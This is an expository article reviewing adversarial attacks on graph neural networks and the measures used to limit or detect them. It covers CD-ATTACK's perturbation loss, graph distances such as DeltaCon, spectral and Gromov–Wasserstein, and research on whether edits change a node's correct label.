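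To test transfer, Li and colleagues ran two other community-detection methods on the edited versions of the two medium-sized graphs. One computes node vectors with Node2vec and groups them by K-means clustering, while the other, ComE, learns the vectors and the communities together. CD-ATTACK had the best result on six of the eight scores, and MBA had the highest M1 on Finance-medium against both methods. CD-ATTACK's M2 against ComE on Finance-medium was 65 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for DICE. Its lead over DICE was much smaller against the Node2vec method on DBLP-medium, where their M2 scores were 21.77 and 21.11 per cent. These tests measure only how well the edits hide people from other algorithms, not whether anyone would notice the edits.

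### The cost comparison

As evidence of stealth, Li and colleagues compared the perturbation loss of the four attacks on DBLP-medium under both encoders, and CD-ATTACK had the lowest loss. They call this unsurprising because their attack is the only one that takes the loss into account when choosing edits. CD-ATTACK also hid the targets better than the baselines did, so its low loss does not come from a weaker attack.

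The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the difference, because Li and colleagues did not run CD-ATTACK without it. A generator that picks a few effective edges might disturb the graph less than random choices even without the penalty. In one example, the attack separated two well-known researchers by deleting one edge, which was not connected to either of them.

The budget was also too small for other constraints to matter much. Ten edits are 0.04 per cent of the edges in DBLP-medium and change the degrees of at most 20 nodes. The KS test on degrees rejects only if about 140 nodes cross the same degree value, so every attack within this budget passes it. Li and colleagues didn't test any detector on the edited graphs, so their results don't show whether a low perturbation loss makes edits harder to find.

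### A successor that counts edges

*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the name CD-ATTACK and the condition that the difference between the graphs must stay below ε, but measures that difference by the number of edited edges instead of the KL loss. The paper does not explain the change. Its corresponding author, Jia Li, was the first author of the 2020 paper.

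The new paper reports hiding scores for the unedited graphs, which the 2020 paper does not. On a DBLP graph of the same size as DBLP-medium, the targets had an M2 of 34.11 per cent before any attack and 44.89 per cent after the new CD-ATTACK, so about three quarters of the final score was present before the attack. Some of the new paper's other figures should be treated with caution. On Photos, a network of products that people buy together, the scores for DICE, MBA and CD-ATTACK are identical to those in the 2020 paper for DBLP-large. The scores for the unedited Cora graph are identical to DICE's 2020 scores on Finance-medium.

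Niu and colleagues also built a defender that edits the attacked graph to make linked nodes more alike. It tends to restore edges between similar nodes and delete edges between dissimilar ones. On DBLP it reduced M2 from 44.89 to 35.67 per cent, nearly the original level. An attacker who anticipated the defender reached 41.02 per cent. In one example, the ordinary attack deleted an edge between two very similar authors, and the defender restored it. The attacker who anticipated this made two edits to less similar pairs instead.

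The 2020 loss might not have heavily penalised the deletion that the defender reversed, because a GCN's weighted average changes little when a node loses a neighbour that resembles the others. A defender who looks for missing links between similar nodes can therefore easily find some edits that have a low perturbation loss.

### Who could use the divergence

The perturbation loss makes more sense for a platform that has kept only the vectors from an earlier run and checks how far they have moved. An observer who still has the original graph does not need it, because they can compare edge lists.

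Such a platform would have to use the same encoder each time. The KL divergence compares vectors entry by entry, so if retraining changed the order of the 16 entries, the loss could be large even with no edits. The platform would also need to know how much the vectors move in an ordinary month. In CD-ATTACK, the surrogate trains on the edited graphs as well as the original, so the encoder changes during the attack. The loss may fall because the attacker has found less disruptive edits or because the encoder has become less sensitive to them. In the extreme case, if the encoder gave every node the same vector, the loss would be zero for any edit.

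Summing the divergences also gives a lower total when the change is spread over many nodes, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are small. Ten nodes that each move a tenth as far as a single node together add only about a tenth as much to the total. The sum is therefore a poor measure of how visible an attack is to an observer who would notice many small shifts in the same direction.

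Some evidence suggests that monitoring representations can expose attacks. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) studied models that map graphs from different domains into one shared space. Hardening the mapping failed against an adaptive attacker, but the attacked inputs were detectable in low-dimensional parts of the representation. This finding may not apply to CD-ATTACK, which is designed to keep the representation in place, because the attacks in that study were designed to move it.

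### Representation change as a measure of damage

Other researchers use the change in node vectors to measure how much harm an attack does. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, maximise it. Their attack injects new nodes when a trained model makes its predictions, and its objective is

$$\max_{S_v}\ \|Z_p-Z\|_F^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|S_v\|_F^2\le\Delta^2$$

where Z holds the vectors of the existing nodes before the attack, Z_p holds them afterwards, and S_v holds the weights of the new connections. The double bars with subscript F stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

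In a two-layer GNN without non-linear functions, injecting nodes whose features are all zero changes the node vectors by exactly S_vS_vᵀH, where H is the feature table multiplied by the learned weights. The most harmful connections follow the dominant eigenvector of HHᵀ, the direction in which the rows of H have the most in common. An attacker who cannot see H uses the model's output Z instead, which requires only one query. Kohli and Sikdar found that performance fell consistently across several tasks, although the attack cannot control which nodes' vectors change or in which direction.

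Two studies of representation measures point the same way. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) tested five GNN architectures under attack and found that the change in their representations followed the misclassification rate as poisoning increased. Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, extended this test with a measure of their own, which compares how two sets of vectors cluster:

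1. Compute the distances between all pairs of nodes in each set, and rescale them so that the two sets are comparable.
2. For every pair of nodes, take the smaller of its two distances.
3. Find the cheapest set of links that connects all nodes, once with the distances from the first set and once with the smaller distances. The score is the difference between the two total lengths.

The divergence requires known node correspondence, as the KL loss does, but it depends only on distances between nodes, so reordering the vectors' entries does not change it. Tulchinskii and colleagues edited between 5 and 25 per cent of the graph and tested a GCN and three models designed to be robust. In general, the divergence rose with the misclassification rate. The exception was GCN-SVD, a defended model, under evasion attacks, where the representation measures behaved differently from the misclassification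 rate. They suggest that such measures can reveal weaknesses that the misclassification rate alone does not.

If larger changes in node representations go with larger errors, penalising those changes weakens the attack as well as limiting its side effects. This matters less for CD-ATTACK, which only needs to move a few people to other communities and can try to leave everyone else's representations unchanged. For an untargeted attack such as Metattack, a low perturbation loss would probably mean that the attack did little damage rather than that it was well hidden.

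Attackers can also use differences between node vectors to choose edges. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, score a possible new edge between a target u and another node v by

$$\frac{-\sum_i h_{u,i}\log h_{v,i}}{\sqrt{d_v+2}}$$

where h_u and h_v are the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN gives the two nodes, and d_v is the degree of v before the attack. The numerator is the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence from h_u to h_v plus a term that depends only on the target. Among candidates of equal degree, the highest score therefore belongs to the node with the largest KL divergence from the target. The denominator favours nodes with few neighbours.

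When the attack added as many edges as the target had neighbours, choosing those with the highest scores made a GCN misclassify 75 per cent of targets on Cora, 62 per cent on Citeseer and 91 per cent on PubMed. Fang and colleagues then used the scores only to shortlist candidates, and searched the shortlist for the combination that most lowered the probability of the correct class. This raised the rates to 97, 95 and 98 per cent. The difference between two nodes' vectors evidently helps to identify harmful edges, but it doesn't capture everything that makes them harmful.

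The results also depend on how the attacker measures that difference. In a separate comparison on Citeseer, the simple version succeeded on 65 per cent of targets with cross-entropy, 67 per cent with cosine distance and 45 per cent with Euclidean distance. On PubMed, it succeeded on 88 per cent with cross-entropy, against 75 and 72 per cent with the other two measures.

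## Distances between whole graphs

CD-ATTACK's divergence depends on the encoder that computes the node representations. Many other measures compare two graphs directly from their edges and return a single number, without a trained model. An attacker can keep this number below a cap, and a defender can flag graphs whose number exceeds it. The measures differ mainly in whether they take node identity into account and how heavily they weigh edits that disconnect a graph.

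### Edit distance

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one graph into another. When the nodes are matched, this distance is the number of edge edits, and capping it gives an edit budget. *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification* (Osselin, Kenlay and Dong, 2023) describes such a limit as a ball centred on the adjacency matrix, with distance measured by the number of flipped node pairs.

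If the nodes are not matched, the distance is the smallest count over all possible matchings, which is NP-hard to find in general. This distance can be far smaller than the number of edits. Suppose nodes 1 and 5 of the six-node graph exchange all their neighbours. This takes eight edits and moves each node into the other class's triangle, but the result is still two triangles joined by a bridge, so the unmatched distance is zero. Every measure below that ignores node identity also gives a distance of zero, although a GNN could well change its prediction for both nodes.

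A weakness of matched edit distance is that it treats all edges alike. Koutra, Vogelstein and Faloutsos (2013) argue in *DELTACON* that removing a bridge between two densely linked groups stops all flow between them, while removing an edge inside one group hardly matters.

### DeltaCon and influence between nodes

DeltaCon compares how strongly each node influences every other node in the two graphs. It computes a table of influences

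$$S=\left[I+\varepsilon^2D-\varepsilon A\right]^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix, D holds the degrees and ε is a small constant, 1/(1 + the largest degree). Ignoring the term with D, the table is roughly I + εA + ε²A² + …, and the entries of Aᵏ count the routes of k steps between two nodes. Short routes therefore count for more than long ones. The distance between the graphs is

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\sqrt{s_{ij}}-\sqrt{s'_{ij}}\right)^2}$$

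and 1/(1 + d) converts it to a similarity between 0 and 1.

With ε = 1/4 for all the six-node graphs, d is 1.10 for the deleted bridge (B), 0.45 for the deleted triangle edge (T) and 0.95 for the swap (S). B has a larger distance than S, even though B is one deletion and S is four edits, because B removes all influence between the triangles. The square roots cause this ranking. Node 1's influence on node 5 is 0.02 in the original graph, but its square root is 0.14, so losing it adds more to the distance. With plain differences, the distances for B, T and S would be 0.40, 0.36 and 0.67, making S the largest.

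Koutra and colleagues require a distance that penalises disconnecting a graph more than other changes. Plain Euclidean distance does not always do this, which is partly why they chose the square roots. They also want targeted changes to count for more than random changes of the same size. That would be useful to a defender, but they use "targeted" in a general sense that does not mean chosen to fool a GNN.

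DeltaCon needs matched nodes and ignores features and labels. The exact version takes time quadratic in the number of nodes. A faster version divides the nodes at random into groups and computes each node's influence on whole groups, in time proportional to the number of edges times the number of groups. It took about 160 seconds on a graph of 1.6 million nodes. The faster version never underestimates the similarity, so any error makes an edited graph look closer to the original.

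### Laplacian eigenvalues

The Laplacian of a graph is the matrix L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees and A is the adjacency matrix. Its eigenvalues, in increasing order, form the graph's spectrum, which does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components, and a small second eigenvalue usually means that deleting a few edges would split the graph. The spectral distance between two graphs is the Euclidean distance between their spectra.

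| Graph | Eigenvalues of L | Distance from original | Distance with normalized Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | – | – |
| B (bridge) | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.62 | 0.41 |
| T (triangle edge) | 0, 0.44, 1, 3, 3, 4.56 | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| S (swap) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 1.23 | 0.67 |

By the unnormalized distance, the four-edit swap is the smallest change, and deleting the bridge is a smaller change than deleting a triangle edge. B disconnects the graph, which lowers the second eigenvalue from 0.44 to 0. This adds only 0.19 to the sum of squares, while the fall of the largest eigenvalue from 4.56 to 3 adds 2.44.

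T reaches the maximum, because a single edge edit can move this spectrum by at most 2. The eigenvalues add up to twice the number of edges, so deleting an edge must lower at least one of them. A swap keeps their sum fixed, so it can leave them almost unchanged.

The last column uses the normalized Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), which scales each edge by the degrees of its endpoints. The swap is now the largest change, and B ranks above T. A paper that reports only "Laplacian distance" therefore doesn't specify which Laplacian it used, even though the choice can change the ranking.

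Neither version compares the eigenvectors, which describe where in the graph each pattern of connection lies. Different graphs can also have the same spectrum. For example, a star with a centre and three leaves has three edges and a square has four, but both have the normalized eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the distance between them is zero.

### An attack that maximises spectral distance

Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, use the normalized version as the attacker's objective rather than as a limit. A GCN layer acts approximately as a filter on the graph's spectrum, so they reason that changing the eigenvalues should disrupt it. Their attack, SPAC, looks for the edits that change the spectrum most within an edit budget. It needs no labels, features or access to the model.

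SPAC gives each possible edit a value between 0 and 1, improves these values by following the gradient of the spectral distance, and then uses them as probabilities to sample whole edits. The gradient formula fails if two eigenvalues are equal, as in symmetrical graphs such as the six-node example, so the algorithm adds a little random noise to the adjacency matrix.

Computing all the eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. A faster version tracks only the 128 lowest and 64 highest. It computes these exactly from time to time and estimates their changes in between. On Cora, this reduced the running time from 213 to 75 seconds. The table shows the percentage of test nodes that a GCN misclassified when the attacks edited 5 per cent of the edges after training.

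| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random edits | 18.9 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| DICE | 20.5 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| SPAC | 22.0 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| PGD | 23.7 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 44.1 |
| PGD with spectral distance | 25.5 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 45.8 |

Unlike SPAC, DICE uses class labels. Here it deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. Adding spectral distance to PGD's objective raised misclassification by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Spectral change evidently harms a GCN, but PGD without that term still did more damage than SPAC on three of the four graphs.

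A cap on spectral distance would rule out SPAC's preferred edits, but Lin and colleagues did not test how much harm an attacker could still do under such a cap. They also found that the combined attack added more edges between classes, and removed fewer, than PGD alone. A defender with labels could look for that pattern directly.

### Distributions of path lengths

Schieber, Carpi and colleagues (2017), in *Quantification of network structural dissimilarities*, start from the shortest paths between nodes. For each node, they record the share of other nodes that are one step away, two steps away, and so on. Their dissimilarity measure combines the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two graphs' average distributions, the difference in how much the distributions vary from node to node, and a smaller term based on node centrality.

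In the six-node graph, seven pairs of nodes are one step apart, four are two steps apart and four are three steps apart. T moves one pair from one step to two. S keeps seven pairs at one step but has six at two steps and two at three. B leaves six pairs at one step and nine with no path. If pairs with no path form a separate category, the square root of the first part, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.07 for T, 0.16 for S and 0.75 for B.

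The method doesn't require matching nodes between the graphs. It searches outward from every node, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of edges. It is sensitive to new edges between distant parts of a graph, since one such edge can shorten thousands of paths. It is much less sensitive to edits inside a dense group, where most pairs of nodes have another short route.

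### Gromov–Wasserstein distance and certificates

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance looks for the matching of nodes that best preserves the distances within each graph. If C_ij is the distance between nodes i and j in one graph, and D_pq is the distance between p and q in the other, it is

$$\mathrm{GW}(C,D)=\min_P\sum_{i,j,p,q}(C_{ij}-D_{pq})^2\,P_{ip}P_{jq}$$

Each entry P_ip is the share of weight that the matching moves from node i to node p. With n nodes in each graph, every row and column of P sums to 1/n, so a node may be matched partly to several nodes in the other graph. Finding P is an optimal-transport problem whose objective depends on pairs of nodes rather than single nodes.

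With shortest-path distances in the six-node graph, T gives 0.06, because only the distance between nodes 1 and 2 changes. S gives 0.56 if every node is matched to itself. Matching node 2 of the original to node 5 of the edited graph, and 5 to 2, lowers the value to 0.33, so the true minimum is at most 0.33. B makes some distances infinite, so the result is also infinite.

No known method finds the best P efficiently in general. *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats* (Jin, Yu and Zhang, 2022) therefore uses a variant that requires P to be orthogonal, up to scaling, instead of non-negative. Computing a lower bound on this variant takes time proportional to n³. The paper also replaces shortest paths with resistance distance, because resistance distance has a closed formula. It is the electrical resistance between two nodes if every edge is a one-ohm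 resistor.

They add a limit on this distance to global and local edit budgets. Their model classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, for which it makes sense to ignore node numbering. To certify a graph, they relax the limits to get a larger set that is easier to check, then test whether the correct class still scores highest everywhere in it. A separate greedy search looks for actual attacks. Some graphs are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

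Jin and colleagues report detailed results for MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules with 17.5 atoms on average. They trained a simple GCN to withstand attacks and allowed up to ten edits in total, with at most one at each node. The share of undecided graphs rose with the edit budget but stayed below 20 per cent. As expected, raising the Gromov–Wasserstein limit from 1 to 10 let more attacks succeed and left fewer graphs certified. The researchers chose both limits for the experiment rather than deriving them from differences between real molecules.

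In a check on one molecule, random edits generally increased the distance, but not at every step. A later edit can make the graph resemble the original again under a different matching. The method also rules out every edit that disconnects a graph, which could be too strict for social networks because people with one friend often lose that friend.

### What the choice of distance changes

The next table collects the scores for the six-node graph. For the path-length measure it gives only the part worked out above.

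| Measure | Matched nodes | Computing cost for n nodes | B | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | yes | proportional to edges | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| DeltaCon | yes | n², or proportional to edges if approximate | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Spectral, unnormalized | no | n³ | 1.62 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| Spectral, normalized | no | n³ | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Path lengths | no | n × edges | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
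| Gromov–Wasserstein | no | no efficient exact method known | infinite | 0.06 | at most 0.33 |

Suppose an ordinary month in this network brings a change like T, the end of one friendship within a group. A defender who sets the limit at T's score would admit both B and S using the unnormalized spectrum, reject both using DeltaCon or the normalized spectrum, and admit B but reject S using edit distance.

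### Low distances as evidence of stealth

In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) use graph distances to argue that their attack on molecule-generating models is hard to detect. The attacker inserts a trigger, a small group of atoms with very rare bonds, into some of the training molecules, so that the model produces invalid molecules when the attacker activates the trigger. They measure the distance between each of 100 clean graphs and its altered version, then average the results.

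| Distance | QM9 | MOSES | GuacaMol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Normalized Laplacian distance | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these low values that the altered graphs are difficult to distinguish from clean ones. But the table has no distances between pairs of clean molecules, so it gives no baseline for judging whether the values are low. The edit distances must also have been rescaled in some way, because the default trigger uses three or five edges to attach to a molecule. GuacaMol has the largest change by edit distance and the smallest by Laplacian distance, so which molecules changed most depends on the measure.

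With the default triggers, the experiment counts an attack as successful when the generated molecule breaks the rules of chemistry. Standard software can check those rules, so an observer who runs it would notice exactly the molecules counted as successes, however small their distance from a clean one. This check is a better test of visibility than the distance, though the experiment doesn't use it to measure stealth.

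### Setting a threshold from natural variation

The same study describes a detector with a better-founded threshold. The detector measures how similar structurally close clean graphs are to one another, learns a cutoff from those values, and flags a new graph if its similarity to clean graphs of the same size falls below the cutoff. The main results give the average distances but not the share of altered graphs that the detector would flag.

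This approach needs many comparable graphs. A single social or citation network has to be compared with its own earlier versions, as with the tolerances for graph statistics. Sun and colleagues also recommend basing the limit on an upper bound for ordinary change. In their survey, they found no clear discussion in earlier research of how to set such limits.

A defender could proceed as follows:

1. Save the graph at regular intervals, such as once a month.
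2. Compute the distance between each snapshot and the next.
3. Set the limit at a high percentile of these distances, for example the 95th.
4. Flag any new snapshot whose distance from the previous one exceeds the limit.

Koutra and colleagues did something close to this when they used DeltaCon to look for unusual events over time in a network of emails at Enron, but they were not looking for edits designed to mislead a model. None of the attack studies above took its limit from snapshots. SPAC had an edit budget of 5 per cent, and the certificates used round numbers.

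The procedure yields only 59 distances from five years of monthly snapshots. About three of them lie above the 95th percentile, so a stricter limit would rest on one or two unusual months. Networks also gain and lose members, and DeltaCon treats a missing member as an isolated node, so a wave of new accounts can raise the distance more than any attack.

The measured distance includes the month's ordinary changes as well as the attacker's edits. Suppose the limit is a DeltaCon distance of 1.2. If the edits shift the influences in a direction unrelated to the ordinary changes, the squared distances add up. The edits can then add a distance of about 0.66 in a month when ordinary change accounts for 1.0, and about 1.09 in a quiet month when it accounts for 0.5. An attacker who can choose the timing would wait for a quiet month, unless the defender adjusts the limit to recent activity.

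Like a global edit budget, even a well-chosen limit on whole-graph distance gives little protection to a single node. DeltaCon's sum can be split into one part per node, so a defender could compare each node's part with its past values or those of nodes of similar degree. This would catch more attacks concentrated on a few nodes, but checking thousands of nodes each month would also raise many more false alarms.

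## Whether the correct label survives the edits

An edited graph can be close to the original by every measure discussed so far even though the target node no longer looks like a member of its old class. Most attack studies assume that the correct label survives the edits. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues tested this assumption on synthetic graphs. They found that common edit budgets allow many graphs in which the target's most likely class has changed, and that GNNs often still predict the old class.

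### Adversarial and over-robust examples

To tell whether the correct label has changed, Gosch and colleagues compare the model f with a reference classifier g, whose prediction they treat as correct. Both definitions require f and g to agree on the target node in the original graph, because a disagreement before any edits is an ordinary error. With two classes, four outcomes are then possible on the edited graph.

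| Reference g | Model f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| same class as before | same class as before | correct prediction |
| same class as before | new class | adversarial example |
| new class | same class as before | over-robust example |
| new class | new class | correct prediction |

A study that only counts changed predictions would treat an over-robust example as a success for the model. It would also record a successful attack when the model f and the reference g both change, even though the model is right. Under these definitions, a model that gives every node the same class has no adversarial examples, because no edit can change its output, but it is over-robust wherever the reference changes.

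### A graph model with a known best classifier

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for a real citation network, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM). The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability, and links any two nodes with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. It draws each node's features from a Gaussian centred on its class mean, and K is the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

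Researchers can therefore set the amount of information in the edges and in the features separately. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) gives each its own signal-to-noise measure. Gosch and colleagues keep p and q fixed in their experiments and vary K.

Because all the probabilities are known, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each class for a node. The reference is the Bayes classifier, which always chooses the most likely class and so makes the fewest errors on average. Gosch and colleagues use it in the simple case where one new node joins a graph whose other labels are all known. If many labels are hidden, the classifier also has to infer the neighbours' classes. Duranthon and Zdeborová derived an algorithm for that case in *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (2023), but only conjecture that it is optimal. *Optimality of Message-Passing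 Architectures for Sparse Graphs* (2023) derives the best classifier that uses only the nodes within a fixed distance of the target, for any number of classes.

### Four edges against three

Suppose the features carry no information and the classes are equally large. If a node has s neighbours in class one and o in class two, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{class one})}{P(\text{class two})}=(s-o)\,\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

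The experiments use p = 0.63 per cent and q = 0.15 per cent, which makes the logarithm on the right 1.44. Each edge therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the neighbour's class by about 4.2. The table shows a node with three neighbours, all in class one, as an attacker links it to members of class two.

| Inserted edges | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class one | 98.7% | 94.7% | 80.8% | 50% | 19.2% | 5.3% |

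The fourth insertion makes class two more likely than class one. It takes four insertions whatever the values of p and q, provided p is larger. Deleting an edge to class one changes the odds exactly as much as inserting one to class two, so any four such edits have the same result. Gosch and colleagues prove that no other choice of edits changes the most likely class in fewer steps.

Informative features raise the number of edits needed to change the correct label. On average, they add K²/2 in favour of the correct class, on a scale where each edge counts for 1.44. This equals about a third of an edge at K = 1, about three edges at K = 3 and nearly nine at K = 5.

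In the six-node graph, nodes 3 and 4 each have one more neighbour in their own class than in the other, and the remaining nodes have a lead of two. Cutting the bridge (B) raises the lead of nodes 3 and 4 to two and makes their labels more certain, although DeltaCon ranks B as the largest of the three changes. Deleting the triangle edge (T) lowers the lead of nodes 1 and 2 to one. Although the swap (S) is the only edit that leaves both the degrees and degree assortativity unchanged, it leaves nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6 with one neighbour in each class, so their edges give almost no evidence about their labels.

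Gosch and colleagues argue that edits could also change the correct label while staying within a limit on homophily. An attacker cannot easily keep feature-based homophily exactly the same, but in a large graph, some nodes in the other class have features typical of the target's class, and the attacker can link the target to those.

### How often common budgets change the label

For each of eight values of K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs of 1,000 nodes and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. With their values of p and q, the average node has about as many neighbours in its own class (3.16) and in other classes (0.74) as in Cora. They then linked each test node to the nodes in the other class whose features were most similar to its own, an attack they call ℓ2-weak, and checked whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. All figures in the table are percentages.

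| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy, features only | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Best possible accuracy, features and edges | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Label changed after 1 insertion | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| after 2 insertions | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| after 3 insertions | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
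| after 4 insertions | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| after as many as the node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| after two more than the degree | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row corresponds to the budget in Nettack's main experiments. After that many cross-class insertions, the node has at least two more neighbours in the other class than in its own, so only the features can still support the original label. If the attacker inserts only as many edges as the node has neighbours, a node whose neighbours all share its class ends up with equally many neighbours in both classes.

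The number of edits needed to change the label grows in proportion to the node's degree. For K up to 3, the average number of edits rarely exceeds the degree. Nodes with few neighbours are therefore the easiest to relabel, and they are also the easiest targets for attacks on GNNs.

These results also make robustness certificates harder to interpret. At K = 1, a model certified against three edits at every test node would misclassify about 47 per cent of those nodes on the edited graph.

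Gosch and colleagues prove that, for a new node in a labelled graph, robustness and accuracy do not conflict if the definition of robustness takes the correct label into account. The Bayes classifier has the lowest error and, when it is also the reference, has no adversarial or over-robust examples. However, a useless model could also score perfectly on both kinds of robustness. If a classifier always contradicts the reference, none of its errors count, because the definition only counts errors where the classifier agrees with the reference on the original graph.

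### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues count how many edits a prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree and average over the test nodes. They call the result R(f). A second count, R(f, g), includes only the edits that the model withstands before the reference changes. The share of over-robustness is

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

For example, suppose a node has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, and its features carry no information about its class. Its correct label changes at the third inserted edge to the other class. With a budget of four insertions, a model that ignores edges keeps the same prediction through all four. Only the first two leave the correct label unchanged, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

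The next table gives this share at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the target's degree. DICE here inserts random edges between nodes of different classes. GR-BCD uses the gradient of the attacked model, whereas Nettack and SGA use a surrogate model. The model without edges is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only the node's own features.

| Attack | GCN | GCN with label propagation | Label propagation alone | Model without edges |
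|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2-weak | 30.3% | 20.9% | 13.7% | 35.6% |
| DICE | 29.2% | 20.0% | 13.4% | 35.0% |
| SGA | 16.9% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 36.4% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 26.4% |
| GR-BCD | 7.6% | 1.9% | – | – |

All six GNN architectures in the study showed over-robustness, but the measured amount depends heavily on the attack. At K = 1.5, the over-robust share for a GCN was 19.8 per cent under ℓ2-weak and 1.4 per cent under GR-BCD. A strong attack such as GR-BCD usually changes the prediction before the label changes, so it rarely reaches the over-robust graphs. A low share under GR-BCD therefore does not mean that the GCN responds correctly when the label does change.

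Weak attacks can also distort comparisons between models. Under DICE, label propagation was by far the least robust method on the conventional measure. When Gosch and colleagues stopped counting edits at the point where the correct label changed, label propagation was the most robust method for K up to 0.5. Rankings under Nettack and GR-BCD changed little after the same correction. Gosch and colleagues conclude that studies on real graphs, where no correction is possible, should use strong attacks adapted to each model.

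### Adding the known labels

Label propagation spreads known labels along edges. It starts with a table Y that holds the known labels and repeats

$$F^{(t)}=\alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y$$

so each node's class scores mix those of its neighbours with its own starting values. To combine the method with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues fill the rows of unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predicted probabilities. This reduced over-robustness for every GNN in the study, and it often increased robustness to real adversarial examples as well.

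A difference in information explains the improvement. The Bayes classifier has the labels of the target's neighbours, whereas a GNN has only their features when it makes a prediction. At K = 0.5 those features carry little information about the class, and the GCN classified 71.5 per cent of test nodes correctly, against 90.3 per cent for the Bayes classifier. Label propagation raised the GCN's accuracy to 86.1 per cent. Some of the over-robustness therefore probably comes from missing information, since any model without the labels would struggle to recognise a cross-class edge. Duranthon and Zdeborová also found that published GNNs can fall considerably short of their algorithm on CSBM graphs, even though some labels are hidden from the algorithm.

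Gosch and colleagues say that label propagation does not reduce accuracy, but their results show small losses when features are highly informative. The GCN's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 93.2 per cent at K = 3 and from 96.0 to 94.7 per cent at K = 5.

### Predictions that withstand dozens of edges

On real graphs, Gosch and colleagues could only measure how many added edges a prediction withstands. They used five citation networks, ranging in size from Citeseer (2,110 nodes) to ogbn-arxiv (169,343 nodes). For each correctly classified target, they chose a wrong class and connected the target to its members, starting with those most similar to the target, until the prediction changed or they had added 128 edges. Using a single class matters when a graph has many, because edges spread over all the wrong classes may not be enough to make the model predict any of them.

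On Cora-ML, most of the GCN's predictions withstood several times as many edge insertions as the target node had neighbours. For nodes with one neighbour, the median was more than ten insertions. When only 20 nodes per class had labels for training, nodes with one neighbour withstood more than 40 insertions on average in each of the four networks tested. That average uses the wrong class that took the most insertions, so an attacker who chose the easiest class could need fewer.

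When most of the graph was labelled, label propagation alone generally changed its prediction after fewer than half as many edge insertions as the GCN did, and it was somewhat less accurate. Adding label propagation to the GCN removed many of the extremely stable predictions. Accuracy fell from 87.1 to 86.7 per cent on Cora-ML and from 85.3 to 84.3 per cent on PubMed.

Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most stable quarter of the GCN's predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust. This is plausible for a paper that starts with one citation and gains dozens to another field, if the citations are genuine, but no reference classifier exists to confirm it. The words in such a paper may be strong enough evidence to justify the original prediction, and the CSBM results show that this depends heavily on the strength of the features.

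*AHSG* (2024) tries to preserve labels on graphs without a known best classifier. It uses latent representations (vectors computed by a model) to separate a graph's primary semantics, which should stay the same, from its secondary semantics, which the attack may change. Like Gosch and colleagues, it argues that neither a budget nor a test on graph properties is enough. Its method still relies on a learned model to identify the primary semantics, and that model may be wrong about the label.

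### When the label does not depend on the edges

A more basic objection is that forged citations do not change what a paper is about. Edge edits do not change a node's original class in the CSBM either, because the class is assigned before any edges exist. Gosch and colleagues use "changed label" to mean that a different class has become the most likely one, given the edited graph. They reply that the labels in a dataset often come from people who judge the nodes, and that a reference classifier can model this judgement. Their reply is reasonable if those people relied on the edges, but less convincing if they read the papers.

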